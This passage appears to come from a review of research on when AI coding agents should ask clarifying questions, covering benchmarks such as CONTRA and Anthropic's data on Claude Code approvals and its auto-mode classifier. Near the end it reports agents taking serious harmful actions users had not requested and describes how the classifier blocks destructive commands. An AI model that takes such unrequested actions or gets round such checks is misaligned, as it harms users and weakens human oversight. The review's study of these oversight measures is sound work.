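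GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, scoring 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted and producing software that passed every test in 67 of the 100 tasks. Claude Opus 5 followed with 84% and 63 tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Models that understood the requirements better also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. But a more capable model is likely to be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how much the questions contributed. Because the instructions required the agents to clarify critical details, *SWE-Clar* doesn't show whether the newest models would have noticed the need to ask without being told.

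### Better choices about when to ask

One approach uses a separate agent to detect gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) found that such a system asked more questions on complex tasks than on simple ones.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a single agent, which rates how much the request leaves unsettled separately from its own confidence. A score of 0 means that the request settles everything, and 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The agent must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. A blind-spot predictor with a threshold works the same way, except that here the agent produces the score itself. Such self-ratings can be unreliable, as Pathak and Krishna's robots showed.

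Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, check instead whether the answer to a question would change the program. Suppose a user wants the most common word in a text but doesn't say what should happen in a tie. The method works as follows:

1. The language model proposes many questions, each with two plausible answers, such as "return the word that appears first" and "return the first word in the alphabet".
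2. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if at least two programs for one answer agree on an output, at least two for the other answer agree on a different output, and this happens on at least one input.
4. It asks one of the questions that remain, then uses the reply to choose the next one or stop.

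The question about ties survives because a text with a tie produces two different words, but a question about which sorting method to use probably would not, because the output would be the same.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 incomplete and 80 complete programming tasks, and the agent could ask at most five questions per task. The table averages the results over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question counts as useful if it matches a gap the agent had not yet asked about.

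| Method | Share of questions that were useful | Share of gaps found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model to ask if necessary | 42% | 19% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33% | 24% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks the user a question when several programs written from the same request behave differently. Programming errors can also cause these differences, which explains many of its needless questions. CONTRA reduces this problem by comparing groups of programs that share an answer. It is the only method in the table that beats plain prompting on both measures, although it still misses more than 60% of the gaps.

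The computer does the extra work instead of the user. Twenty candidate questions that reach the third step require 120 programs, which may be worthwhile if it saves a developer from several pointless interruptions. But the check only establishes that the answer makes a difference, not how much the difference matters. A question about ties in a word game and one about rounding in a payroll system would both pass. To decide which is worth an interruption, the agent would still need to know how much harm a wrong guess would cause.

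Training can also improve this choice. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. Under these two terms alone, asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a gap exceeds 0.1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 25%. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found. In a task with four gaps, this adds 0.25 for each gap found and lowers the threshold to 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%.

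After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and completed more of the 30 held-out tasks in each field. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, so it is less likely to have merely memorised which details tend to be missing from one kind of request, though 30 tasks is a small test. *Asking What Matters* (2026) bases its training on which missing information most affects success. The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek often asked about code details the user didn't know, while the Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked about the behaviour the user wanted.

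*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) describes the method most similar to a blind-spot predictor. A small open model calculates how likely it would have been to write what the agent wrote. A predictor uses these likelihoods and checked outcomes to learn which actions tend to fail, and a gate can then stop an action before it runs. This lowered the rate of execution errors by 6 to 8 percentage points and the cost of running the agents by 14% to 19%. Like the original predictor, it can flag errors even when the agent is confident. But the pit-stop query runs without an error even when the cut-off is wrong, so a predictor can't learn to flag it from execution errors. It would need examples in which a user rejected the result.

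### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Unlike benchmarks, where the researchers know what is missing, real use shows how people and agents behave when nobody knows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, but the company was studying its own coding agent, Claude Code, and used Claude to classify the sessions.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic gives these common reasons for the stops:

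| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic points out that asking more questions on harder tasks doesn't establish that the agent asked at the right moments, even though a sensible rule would produce that pattern. Usage data also leaves out the gaps that neither the agent nor the user noticed, which can be counted only with tests such as *HiL-Bench*.

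As users gained experience, they more often let the agent run without approving individual actions, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction.

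Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking every action in advance to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. But people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An uninterrupted turn is also weak evidence that the agent was right, because the developer may have been away. In Catcher, by contrast, the oracle stayed silent only when an action was acceptable.

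From August to December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes may be partly due to staff learning to write clearer requests.

### When people approve without reading

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

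According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them. The comparison shows that users are willing to refuse when they have a real decision to make, though plans may also contain more to object to. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

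In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

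Habituation would produce this pattern, but the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, which could explain part of the decline.

Habituation changes when a request is worthwhile. Let k be the share of harmful actions that the person catches. With a penalty of C for an error and c_q for a request, asking beats acting if

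p_e > c_q / (k × C).

With the earlier penalties of 100 and 1, asking a person who catches everything is worthwhile when the risk is above 1%. If the person catches only 17% (k = 0.17), the threshold rises to about 6%, and at k = 0.05 it is 20%. Each needless request can therefore make later ones less useful, including those about real dangers. A rule that treats each request separately ignores this effect, as it does the queue behind a robotaxi's question.

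Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched approval requests off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off. Another option is to avoid risky states by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't reach anything valuable. This is safe, but someone has to configure access for each new capability.

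In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, it made this the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The classifier blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to asking the user for approval.

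The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had rejected 6 and approved 110. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% under the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic published these results to support its change of default, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

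The classifier reduces requests for permission, which leaves users more attention for questions about what they want, but it doesn't generate those questions. An agent that counts pit stops with the wrong cut-off damages nothing and stays inside the user's environment, so its mistake isn't the kind of action the classifier is meant to block.
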